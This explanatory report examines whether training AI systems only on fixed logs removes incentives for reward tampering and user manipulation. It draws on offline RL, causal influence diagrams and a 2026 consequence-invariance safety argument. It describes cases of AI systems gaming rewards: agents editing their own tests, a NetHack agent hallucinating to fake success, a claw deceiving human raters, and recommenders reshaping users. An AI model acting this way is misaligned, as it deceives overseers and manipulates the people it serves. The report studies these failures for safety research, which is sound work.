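# Does training only on fixed logs remove incentives for reward tampering and manipulation?

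## What training on fixed logs means and what it is meant to prevent

Training on fixed logs means training a machine-learning system on records that people or older systems produced before training began. During training, the system takes no actions in the world, such as showing a page to a reader or moving a robot arm, and receives no new data. The usual reasons for this approach are practical. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial, cites the expense of collecting data in robotics, education and healthcare, and the danger of letting a half-trained system drive a car. AI safety researchers see a further advantage, because a system that cannot affect the world during training seems to have no opportunity, and so no reason, to learn that doing so raises its score.

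Whether that follows depends on what happens before and after training. Suppose a newspaper has logs of every front page its website showed last year, including who visited, which story was at the top, and whether the reader clicked. In January its engineers train a recommender on these logs to predict which story each reader will click. Training takes a weekend, and no reader sees the recommender's output during that time. On Monday the engineers start using it to choose front-page stories, and its choices change some readers. One who sees crime stories every morning comes to expect them, while another tires of them and cancels the subscription. The website logs all of this, and the next January the engineers train a new version on the new logs.

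The recommender could not have manipulated anyone during the weekend, but from Monday on it could, whether or not anything in its training had favoured manipulation.

### The log and the learner

A *fixed log* is a dataset that is recorded before training starts and that the learner's outputs during that training run cannot change. The *behaviour policy* is the person, rule or earlier model that chose the actions in the log. At the newspaper, this is the editors or software that laid out last year's front pages.

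In *supervised prediction*, the log consists of pairs: an input x (a reader and a story) and an outcome y (click or no click). The learner adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the total error

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y),

where f(x; θ) is the prediction, ℓ measures how far it lies from y, and the sum runs over the pairs in the log. Those pairs stay the same whatever θ is. Brandfonbrener (2023), in *Bridging the Gap from Supervised Learning to Control*, contrasts this with the ordinary way of learning to control something, where the learner's own choices determine which data it sees next.

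*Offline reinforcement learning* also uses a fixed log, but for sequences of decisions. Each entry holds a situation s, the action a that the behaviour policy took, the reward r that followed, and the next situation s′. The learner looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with a high expected long-run reward

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The expectation is over what would happen if π itself were acting. So the objective concerns the consequences of the learner's future actions, although the data contain only the consequences of someone else's, and the learner has to estimate the one from the other. It cannot check its estimates by trying an untested action, a limitation that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as the reason why learning offline is harder. A simpler method, *behaviour cloning*, ignores the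 reward and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions.

In *online learning*, the learner's actions affect its training data again, because each update uses data produced by the current version. Developers have good reason to want this. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and fully online training of language models on mathematics problems and on following instructions. The online and semi-online versions did about equally well, and both did much better than the offline ones.

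If the learner never acts during training, none of its outputs can reach a user, a sensor, a human rater or the program that computes the reward until the run ends. Its outputs can't alter the log, and it can't try a trick and have an update reinforce it for working. But the behaviour policy did act, and may well have influenced people while it was producing the log. Training on a fixed log also doesn't restrict what the system does after deployment.

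The term "offline" also often leaves open how developers choose the final model. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, reserve the name "zero-shot" for the strict case, in which developers train one policy, deploy it, and never adapt it. In looser versions, developers train several policies offline and test them in the live environment before choosing one, choose among them after deployment based on their results, or keep training a deployed policy on fresh data. According to Jackson and colleagues, many papers on "offline" methods implicitly test policies before choosing, because the researchers tuned the training settings through repeated live evaluation. Although no policy in such a project acts during its own training run, the developers still learn how the candidates perform in the world and keep the ones that do well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues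 (2026), whose safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on fixed data, therefore also require that what happens after deployment not affect the choice of later predictors.

### Tampering, manipulation and induced shift

*Reward tampering* means raising the recorded reward by altering the reward function, its inputs or the feedback, instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes tampering from exploiting a badly designed reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such exploits, includes one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players but never finished the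 race. The score was a poor measure of winning, but this wasn't tampering, because the agent didn't alter the scoring program or the information reaching it.

Altering the reward function itself is easiest to picture with coding agents, which developers often grade by running tests. An agent that reads the test cases and writes a program to return exactly those answers is gaming the tests, but it alters the reward function if it edits the test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a separate audit for such edits and counts each one as reward hacking, even when the submitted code is correct.

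Feedback tampering becomes possible when people correct or train the reward function while the agent is acting. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. A user stands on one square and fixes the mistake if the agent passes through it. By walking around the user, the agent keeps getting reward for rocks. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward-function tampering, but this report names it separately because much of the feedback in recommenders and chatbots comes from their users.

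The inputs are the information the reward function receives about the world. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent earned this reward 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so nearby monsters looked like random other creatures. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the reward program, which checked only what appeared next to the agent, recorded a success. In an older robotics experiment from the same collection, a claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human raters believed it had grasped the object.

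The NetHack agent and the claw both learned these tricks by trial and error in the environment that gave the reward. A learner confined to a fixed log makes no trials of its own, which is a large part of the method's appeal, although the log may contain trials made by others.

*User manipulation* means changing what users want, believe or do in ways they would not endorse, because this improves the system's score. For example, a video service that maximises viewing time might draw people into a long series, using no information about them except that those who have watched six episodes tend to watch the seventh. This example is adapted from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which found no agreed definition of manipulation and sorted the existing ones by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Definitions still differ in more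 recent work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises covertness, where the system steers the user toward an objective that the user cannot see. The definition used here requires an incentive because that matters most for the question of fixed logs. It therefore excludes a model that merely copies manipulative passages from its training text, although the user may not notice the difference.

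*Auto-induced distributional shift*, the broadest of these terms, is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The term comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), whose paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* starts with a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting or because its readers become easier to predict, either because their tastes narrow or because the unpredictable ones leave. By contrast, a crash-prediction system trained on summer data faces a shift when it first encounters snow, but its outputs did not cause that shift.

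Some systems are meant to induce a shift in their own data. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted do not happen, which changes its data and makes its predictions false. Krueger and colleagues distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by the system's purpose. The alarm serves its purpose by reducing collisions, whereas a recommender that drives away readers whose behaviour is hard to predict has not become any better at modelling the readers it was built to serve. A ban on all influence would therefore rule out useful systems along with harmful ones, so controls should target training that favours influence nobody asked for.

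### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The word "incentive" can refer to three separate facts about a system, which Krueger and colleagues name separately. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and data. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

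If crime readers are the easiest to predict, turning everyone into a crime reader would improve the newspaper's click predictions, so an incentive to do so is present. The incentive stays hidden from a learner whose training never shows it how today's front page affects next month's readers, however large that effect is. Training that does show these effects reveals the incentive, but the learner may still not pursue it, perhaps because readers' tastes are too hard to change or because there is too little data.

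This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that does not change its readers may have no revealed incentive to do so, or it may have one but lack the ability to act on it. In the second case, a stronger model trained the same way could behave quite differently. Krueger and colleagues built easy test environments to avoid this ambiguity.

Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers can still change them by accident, and has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues think designers should often want this, since people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

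Whether a fixed log removes the incentive or only hides it depends on which clicks we use to measure performance. Influencing readers can't improve the recommender's accuracy on last year's clicks, so by that measure there is no incentive. But the newspaper cares about accuracy on next year's clicks, which influence can improve. By that measure the incentive is present throughout, and the fixed log only hides it from the learner. Krueger and colleagues take this second view. They list offline training among the common ways of hiding such incentives and call it "potentially brittle", because a change elsewhere in the training procedure may reveal the incentive. The test set, the data that practitioners hold back to measure a finished model, is a similar case. Fitting the model to the test set would always improve its measured performance, and practitioners prevent this only for as long as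 they keep the test set away from the learner.

### Where influence can pay

Each stage of the newspaper's schedule raises a separate question. Does anything reward the learner for influencing its own data during the weekend of training? Does the trained system influence readers in the months after Monday? When the records of those months become the new log next January, does anything reward the influence the system had?

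A recommender may change its readers a good deal even if nothing in its training favoured doing so, because people respond to what they see. Research on tampering has concentrated on systems that learn while they act. Everitt and colleagues modelled that case with causal diagrams. They expected many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form, but left the details for later work.

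It also matters when the influence produces clicks. Suppose that last March the newspaper's editors gave some readers an alarming health story every morning, and that by June those readers were clicking on six stories a day while similar readers clicked on four. The March front pages and the June clicks are in the same log. A learner that predicts each click separately does not connect the June clicks to the March stories. An offline reinforcement learner that adds up clicks over the year can trace the extra clicks back to March, and may estimate that running alarming health stories increases the total. Although the editors, not the learner, influenced these readers, the resulting clicks are in the log, so a policy trained on it can learn to repeat the influence. This requires a log that follows the same readers for long enough, because unconnected single clicks would not show the link between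 the March stories and the June clicks.

Other kinds of influence produce a benefit only in a later log. If the recommender spends this year making readers more predictable, the benefit appears in this year's records, which did not exist when it was trained, so no update during that weekend could have reinforced that behavior. It can be rewarded only outside the training run, when engineers retrain on the new records or keep the version whose numbers went up.

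Deployment records do affect later models, sometimes with odd results. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave extra weight to clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. In the week of the campaign, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed a taste for celebrity content that the recommender had been underserving, and that the recommender then updated on the users' responses. The random assignment makes the lasting effect hard to doubt. The update's role is an inference, supported by data on how the feeds changed afterwards and for whom. The platform's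 staff chose the campaign, so the recommender was not rewarded for influencing users through its own choices. But its later behaviour apparently depended on how people had reacted to an earlier feed, and a recommender's own choices produce such reactions every day.

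## Why a fixed log gives the learner no reason to influence its data

Over the weekend, the training program adjusts the parameters θ of the newspaper's recommender to lower its error on last year's clicks. Suppose two settings of θ predict those clicks equally well, but from Monday on, one would choose front pages that slowly turn everyone into a crime reader, while the other would leave readers' tastes alone. Because both settings have the same error, the training program does not favor the one that changes readers.

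The same point holds in symbols. If the recorded outcomes y depended smoothly on θ, a small change in θ could change the total error in two ways:

dL/dθ = Σ [ (∂ℓ/∂f)·(∂f/∂θ) + (∂ℓ/∂y)·(∂y/∂θ) ].

The ∂f/∂θ term is the gain from moving the prediction closer to the outcome, and the ∂y/∂θ term is the gain from moving the outcome closer to the prediction by influencing the data. In a fixed log, ∂y/∂θ is zero for every pair, so the learner can gain only by predicting better. This is true however capable the learner is, which makes the argument attractive to people who worry about very capable systems.

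### Reading incentives off a diagram

Researchers make this argument precise with *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces them with the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is a *decision node*, and the user's fitness, which the program tries to maximise, is a *utility node*. The other variables, the user's physical activity and the step count from a fitness tracker, are *chance nodes*. Most arrows represent causal influence. For example, activity affects the step count, and both activity and calorie intake affect fitness. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the decision-maker has that information when choosing, as with the arrow from the step count to the recommendation.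 The diagram shows which variables can affect which, but not how large the effects are.

Under the 2019 paper's definition, a program has an incentive to intervene on any variable it would benefit from setting at will. Physical activity meets this definition, although the recommendation doesn't affect it in the diagram. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could cause this. They proposed a narrower definition, which also requires that the decision can affect the variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this narrower kind of incentive an *instrumental control incentive*.

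Call the decision D, the variable X and the utility U. Let X_d be the value X would have taken under some other decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility that would follow if X took that value while the actual decision stayed in place. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some alternative decision d for which

E[ U(X_d) | situation ] ≠ E[ U | situation ].

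Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online would change attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to influence it.

The diagram alone can rule out such incentives. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from D through X to U. Only the "only if" half matters for fixed logs. If no path leads from D to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If no path leads from X to U, then replacing X with X_d does not change U. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

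A path, however, shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effects along it may be zero in a particular system. Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering therefore notes that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. This is enough for the argument about fixed logs, which only has to show that such a goal is absent.

### Where the path is missing, and where it is not

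For the newspaper, let the decision be the choice of θ and let the utility be accuracy on last year's log. The diagram then contains these routes:

θ → predictions → accuracy on last year's log

last year's editors → last year's log → accuracy on last year's log

θ → front pages from Monday → readers → next year's log

Changing last year's log could raise accuracy, so under the broad 2019 definition there would be an incentive to intervene on it. But no arrow leads from θ to that log, because it existed before training began. The choice of θ does affect readers, perhaps a great deal, but no arrow leads from them to accuracy on last year's log. Only the predictions lie on a path from θ to accuracy. This no-path argument allows for large effects on readers, as long as those effects are not rewarded in training.

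Krueger and colleagues draw a similar diagram for supervised learning in which every example comes independently from one unchanging distribution, and mark the incentive to shift the data as absent. The incentive is present when they let predictions affect later data.

Reinforcement learning in a live environment has the missing path. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the reward at each step is

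R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

and the two Θs are part of the world. Each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. A visit to the user sets them to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An action can therefore raise later rewards by changing the reward function, along the path

action → reward parameters → reward,

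as well as by moving diamonds. According to Everitt and colleagues, the optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. A learner that only fits a record of someone else's game cannot flip anything in that record, though offline reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because its objective is future reward.

A predictor's answers can affect its reward by changing the events it predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a system that forecasts share prices and receives its labels after traders have acted on the forecast. If it forecasts that a share will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt, which would make the forecast accurate and earn full reward. The causal path runs from the forecast through the traders and the price to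 the reward. Training the same network on prices from before it existed removes this path. Counterfactual oracles also remove it, by basing the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer.

A fixed log cuts the path between the learner and the data, but developers can also cut a path nearer the reward. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, and leaves out rewards from later steps. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has one only on the current step's state, reward and approval. The second agent's actions still affect later states, but those states no longer lead to anything that training rewards.

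### Acting "as if" the answer changed nothing

After deployment, the answers do reach people. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues write that a supervised system then "keeps acting *as if* its answer does not affect the label", whether or not it does. They reason that deployment freezes the parameters and no more reward arrives, which is why they call the system's utility at this stage "a kind of fiction". But the system still behaves as though it were pursuing its training objective, so the incentives in that objective help predict what it does. A forecaster could gain nothing in training by moving a price, so after deployment it should keep forecasting the price the evidence points to, even where it could bring about a different one.

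This claim implies only that training never rewarded the system for changing labels, so no update strengthened a tendency to do so on that basis. The deployed system may still change them. For example, a forecaster trained on old prices may see real warning signs, predict a collapse and cause one by predicting it, because it doesn't account for its own effect.

A system with no incentive to influence its data can still learn that predictions affect outcomes. For example, old price records include days on which a well-known analyst's forecast moved a share price, and a good predictor can learn from them that forecasts move prices. How the system will use that knowledge is partly an empirical question. The "as if" claim treats the system as a rational agent with the training objective, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that actual behaviour depends on details of the implementation. A log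 in which the system's own answers never affected anything does not directly test how it behaves when they do.

### Testing the premises

Written out in full, the argument for relying on a fixed log has four premises:

1. Nothing the learner outputs during training can change the recorded data or rewards.
2. Nobody chose or filtered the log in response to the model's outputs.
3. The diagram captures every way in which influence on people could affect what training selects.
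4. The trained model does only what training rewarded.

From these it would follow that the trained model doesn't try to influence its data.

In ordinary supervised training, the learner cannot change the log, because its predictions are used only to calculate the error. But a fixed dataset does not guarantee a fixed log. For example, developers who train a language model to write code may start from an unchanging file of programming problems but compute the reward by running whatever programs the model writes, so the rewards are not fixed. If one of those programs can edit its own tests, the model's parameters can affect the reward through the tests.

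Next year's log depends on this year's recommender, but the weekend's training objective does not include accuracy on that log. Bengio and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that training on a fixed dataset does not reward a model for manipulating the collection of future data. They call training *consequence-invariant* if no training signal favours a model because of the effects of deploying it.

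Filtering is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineers train a trial version on Saturday and see that it does badly on readers with varied tastes. They delete those readers from the log as noise and train again on Sunday. The log doesn't change during Sunday's run, but the trial version's parameters have already influenced it through the engineers. If they discard the trial version and start afresh, it gains nothing from the deletion. But suppose Sunday's run continues from Saturday's parameters, or the engineers make twenty versions, each with its own filtered log, and keep the one with the lowest error. Versions whose outputs led the engineers to delete difficult readers then have an advantage. Comparing all the versions on the same unfiltered test file would remove most of that advantage.

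Even specialists have had trouble with the premise that the diagram captures every relevant influence. *Agent Incentives* considers a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. The recommendations may change those opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the paper finds no incentive to change them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, shows that this verdict depends on where the click model came from. If developers fitted it to past user data, as is common, the way people respond to influence has already shaped its predictions. If earlier users had reacted differently to alarming stories, the model would predict different numbers of clicks, and the recommender would choose different stories.

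Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence, since the system adapts to how its recommendations change people. To show this dependence, they add a node for each variable's *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its causes. A path then runs from the rule by which opinions change, through the rule that computes predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. They also think the clicks in the 2021 paper were probably meant to be computed another way, but the original diagram looks the same in both cases.

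This is a serious gap for fixed logs because a log like the newspaper's, which records alarming health stories in March and extra clicks in June, contains this kind of information.

A diagram can also mislead by leaving out part of the system. Some reinforcement learners consist of a critic, which estimates the reward each action would bring, and an actor, which takes the action with the best estimate. Kenton and colleagues, following up a doubt that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019, discuss a diagram in which only the critic makes decisions. It shows no incentive to influence the world, although the actor and critic together are trying to influence it. The newspaper's system is similar from Monday on. The recommender estimates clicks, and a ranking rule puts the story with the highest estimate at the top. An analysis of the estimates alone would miss the combined effect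 of the recommender and the ranking rule.

The last premise extends the argument from the training process to the trained model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with a thermostat. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. Similarly, reinforcement learning in a changed environment would produce a different policy, while a finished policy with frozen parameters generally won't adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. Language models are harder to classify because they can change their behavior when a prompt describes different consequences, even though their parameters stay the same.

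In the diagram for a fixed log, the decision-maker is the training process. The diagram shows what that process selects for, but not what the selected parameters compute. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis of tampering in the same way, setting aside the possibility that a learned model itself optimises for something else.

The two settings of the recommender predict last year's clicks equally well, so training neither favors nor penalizes the one that would turn everyone into a crime reader. Which setting the engineers have on Monday depends on things like the starting parameters, the network's architecture and the order in which the program went through the log. They should expect the harmless one only if they have some further reason to think that harmful settings are rare among those that fit the data.

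## A 2026 safety argument for predictors trained on fixed data

Bengio and colleagues try to supply that further reason. They set conditions on how developers prepare the data and train a predictor, and argue that training under these conditions will almost never produce a dangerous one. Most of them work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build a predictor this way. LawZero calls the whole design the Scientist AI.

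The predictor answers questions about the world with probabilities. Researchers have long hoped that a machine that only answers questions would be safe, but Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that earlier plans were flawed because their designers assumed they would have to reward the machine for predicting well in the future. Such a machine could earn more reward by lying now if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Training only on past data removes the reward for future predictions.

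### The target of training

The training data are a fixed set of n statements, written Dₙ, that the developers take to be true. The developers also choose a *prior*, P₀, which gives a probability to each of many possible causal models of the world before any data come in, for instance by favouring models with short descriptions. The target of training is the *posterior*, the probabilities that follow from updating the prior on the data:

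Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where x is what the question takes as given and y is the statement in doubt.

Suppose the newspaper's log shows that readers who saw alarming health stories in March clicked more in June. The stories may have caused the extra clicks, or those readers may already have been keener. If the prior gives each explanation a probability of 1/2, and the log is three times as likely under the first, then the posterior gives the first a probability of 3/4. The calculation doesn't take into account what the newspaper would earn if its editors believed this answer.

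Training minimises an objective J(Q), where Q is the predictor. J is zero if Q gives the posterior's answer to every question, and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a real predictor will only approach it. The posterior may also be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest in the narrow sense that the effects of giving an answer do not influence what the answer is.

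Their ban on training signals about the actual, predicted or desired effects of deployment covers the objective, the rule for updating the parameters and the rule for choosing a checkpoint (a version saved during training). The newspaper's engineers could choose the checkpoint with the lowest error on the old log, but they couldn't choose one because it won the most clicks in a week's trial. Covering predicted effects matters because a training program could also simulate the future and reward answers that would make later predictions easier. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio excluded such anticipated interactions along with real ones.

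The predictor may still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for misjudging how many readers a front page will drive away, but not for driving them away. For questions about the predictor's own influence, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, proposes asking how probable an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, for several values of q. The training program treats q as set from outside and sends no signal back through it. The overview calls getting accurate answers to such questions an open problem.

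A fixed log can also pass on unwanted goals because most text comes from people who were trying to persuade, sell or flatter, and a model that imitates them may pick up their habits. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to mark each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a checked proof, or as something a particular source said. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page that calls the Earth flat is recorded as a true statement about what the Society wrote. The predictor has to explain why someone wrote the claim, and in doing so must always consider whether it is true. Users can then ask what shape the Earth is, instead of what a person would say about it. The paper lists what this marking must achieve but gives no finished procedure.

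### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to express the ban on consequence signals mathematically. Suppose that next spring the newspaper will toss a fair coin to decide whether readers in the north or the south get a new layout. Swapping heads with tails and north with south in every possible future leaves the past unchanged. If the prior treats the two regions alike, the swapped futures are exactly as probable under it as the originals. The evidence then gives no reason to treat the two sets of futures differently, so the only reason to do so would be a preference about who gets the layout.

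A relabelling σ is a one-to-one mapping of possible worlds onto possible worlds. It must leave every past variable unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. The past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it, while the predictor's deployed answers belong to the future. If x is a statement, σx is the statement that holds in exactly the relabelled versions of the worlds where x held. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such σ,

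Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

So the probability that the north gets the layout given heads must equal the probability that the south gets it given tails.

An objective is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q answers its relabelled version. A training process is invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is as likely as a step from Q to Q′. An untrained network makes lopsided errors, so it will almost certainly fail the condition on predictors. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose invariance on the objective and the training process instead.

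The posterior does satisfy the condition on predictors, and the proof is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

A relabelling leaves the past alone, so Dₙ is the same as σDₙ. The numerator is then the prior probability of the relabelled version of "y and x and Dₙ", and the denominator that of the relabelled version of "x and Dₙ". Since relabelling preserves prior probabilities, we can drop σ from both:

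P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

The proof replaces Dₙ with σDₙ, a step that requires the log to be fixed. If the predictor's deployed answers could affect records in its own dataset, those records would belong to the future, and a relabelling could change them.

An objective that rewards outcomes fails the test. Suppose J scores one of two equally accurate predictors higher because deploying it leads to the north getting the new layout. Swapping north and south would reverse the scores, so J(Q) and J(σQ) would differ. Bengio and colleagues present this as an informal argument about typical cases and leave the exact relation between the symmetry and the ban on consequence signals to future work.

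### A random walk that follows its forecast

A simple example shows what invariance rules out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces a probability q that the marker will go right. The actual probability is then q, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Any forecast within that range is therefore self-fulfilling.

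Accuracy alone doesn't rule out a predictor that steers the marker. For example, a predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the marker is below 3, 1/4 whenever it is above 3, and 1/2 when it is at 3. All its forecasts would be correct, and the marker would end up hovering around 3.

Consider the relabelling that swaps left and right in all future steps and replaces each forecast q with 1 − q. For a marker at position z, invariance requires

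Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

For an invariant predictor, the push to the right, b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2, satisfies b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) = 0 and there is no push at 0. The steering predictor outputs 3/4 at position 1, a push of 1/4 to the right. An invariant predictor that did the same would have to output 1/4 at position −1, pushing the marker left and away from 3. No invariant predictor can therefore push the marker towards 3 from every other position. It could hold the marker near 3 once chance had taken it to the right, but it would have to hold it near −3 just as firmly after a move to the left, so it couldn't make 3 a more likely destination than −3.

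Invariance does not rule out a predictor that steers the marker towards 0. For example, a predictor that announces 1/4 to the right of 0 and 3/4 to the left satisfies b(−z) = −b(z), and it keeps pulling the marker back to 0. Similarly, if readers' tastes were equally likely to drift towards crime or towards sport, invariance would exclude a predictor that pushed all their tastes towards crime, but not one that stopped their tastes from changing.

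More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a starting position chosen at random after deployment. Rotating the ring is now a relabelling too, so an invariant predictor must give the same forecast at every position and can't favour any of them. Bengio and colleagues say the question of how many such symmetries protect against a real harm is critical, but they do not analyse it.

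The protection also depends on the prior. Swapping left and right counts as a relabelling only because the example's prior assigns equal probability to all possible forecasts. If the prior instead put all its probability on the system announcing the forecasts that steer the marker to 3, the posterior would give those forecasts, and by the proof above they would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way, so they ask for a broad prior with no built-in preference about outcomes, and for data that nobody has selected to steer the result.

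### Bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor

Training stops before the predictor matches the posterior exactly, so the argument also has to cover imperfect predictors. The developers first name a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, log(p / (1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail can also check the actions of other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system compares the predicted harms with set thresholds before allowing it.

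A predictor counts as *dangerous* if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, under the posterior Pₙ, by more than a set limit. Such a predictor must usually underestimate harm repeatedly, so that its own guardrail lets the harmful answers through.

Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into bands with roughly equal values of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictors are random, as they are before training. C_bad limits how far training can raise that share. In every band and at every step, the share among trained predictors is at most C_bad times the share among random ones. The theorem states that, at any step of training,

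P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

To prove it, let p(B) be the probability that the predictor is in band B at that step. Then

P(dangerous) = Σ p(B) · P(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ p(B) · C_bad · R_shell = C_bad · R_shell,

where the sums run over all bands and the p(B) add up to 1. This is simple algebra once we assume that C_bad exists, as Bengio and colleagues say themselves. If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. Consequence-invariance doesn't appear in the theorem at all. It is a reason to expect C_bad to be small.

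The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and 100 users are harmed only if the guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same point with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

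Yet Go programs routinely win, because their developers train them to. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is meant to find them. So the rarity of dangerous predictors before training is reassuring only if training doesn't also lead towards them. Bengio and colleagues argue that training doesn't directly select for them, because no training signal indicates which predictors would cause H. Training would favor them only if they were accidentally linked to something that does affect it, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss.

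An appendix splits the bound for a single band into four parts:

P(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here dΨ measures how rare dangerous patterns of error are in the band, and d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer. N is the number of different patterns that could bring about H, K₀ measures how far the random starting point favours them, and K measures how well the features that guide training pick out dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow with the number of mistakes that H requires, and that number is far smaller than d. If so, dΨ easily outweighs the other terms, but they have not proved that neural networks meet this expectation.

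### Doubts about the two factors

The chatbot calculation treats the mistakes as independent. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so one false belief, such as that growing dependent on a chatbot never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative. Without independence, though, we can infer very little about R_shell from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if the dangerous errors lie in directions where a large volume of predictors has almost the same loss.

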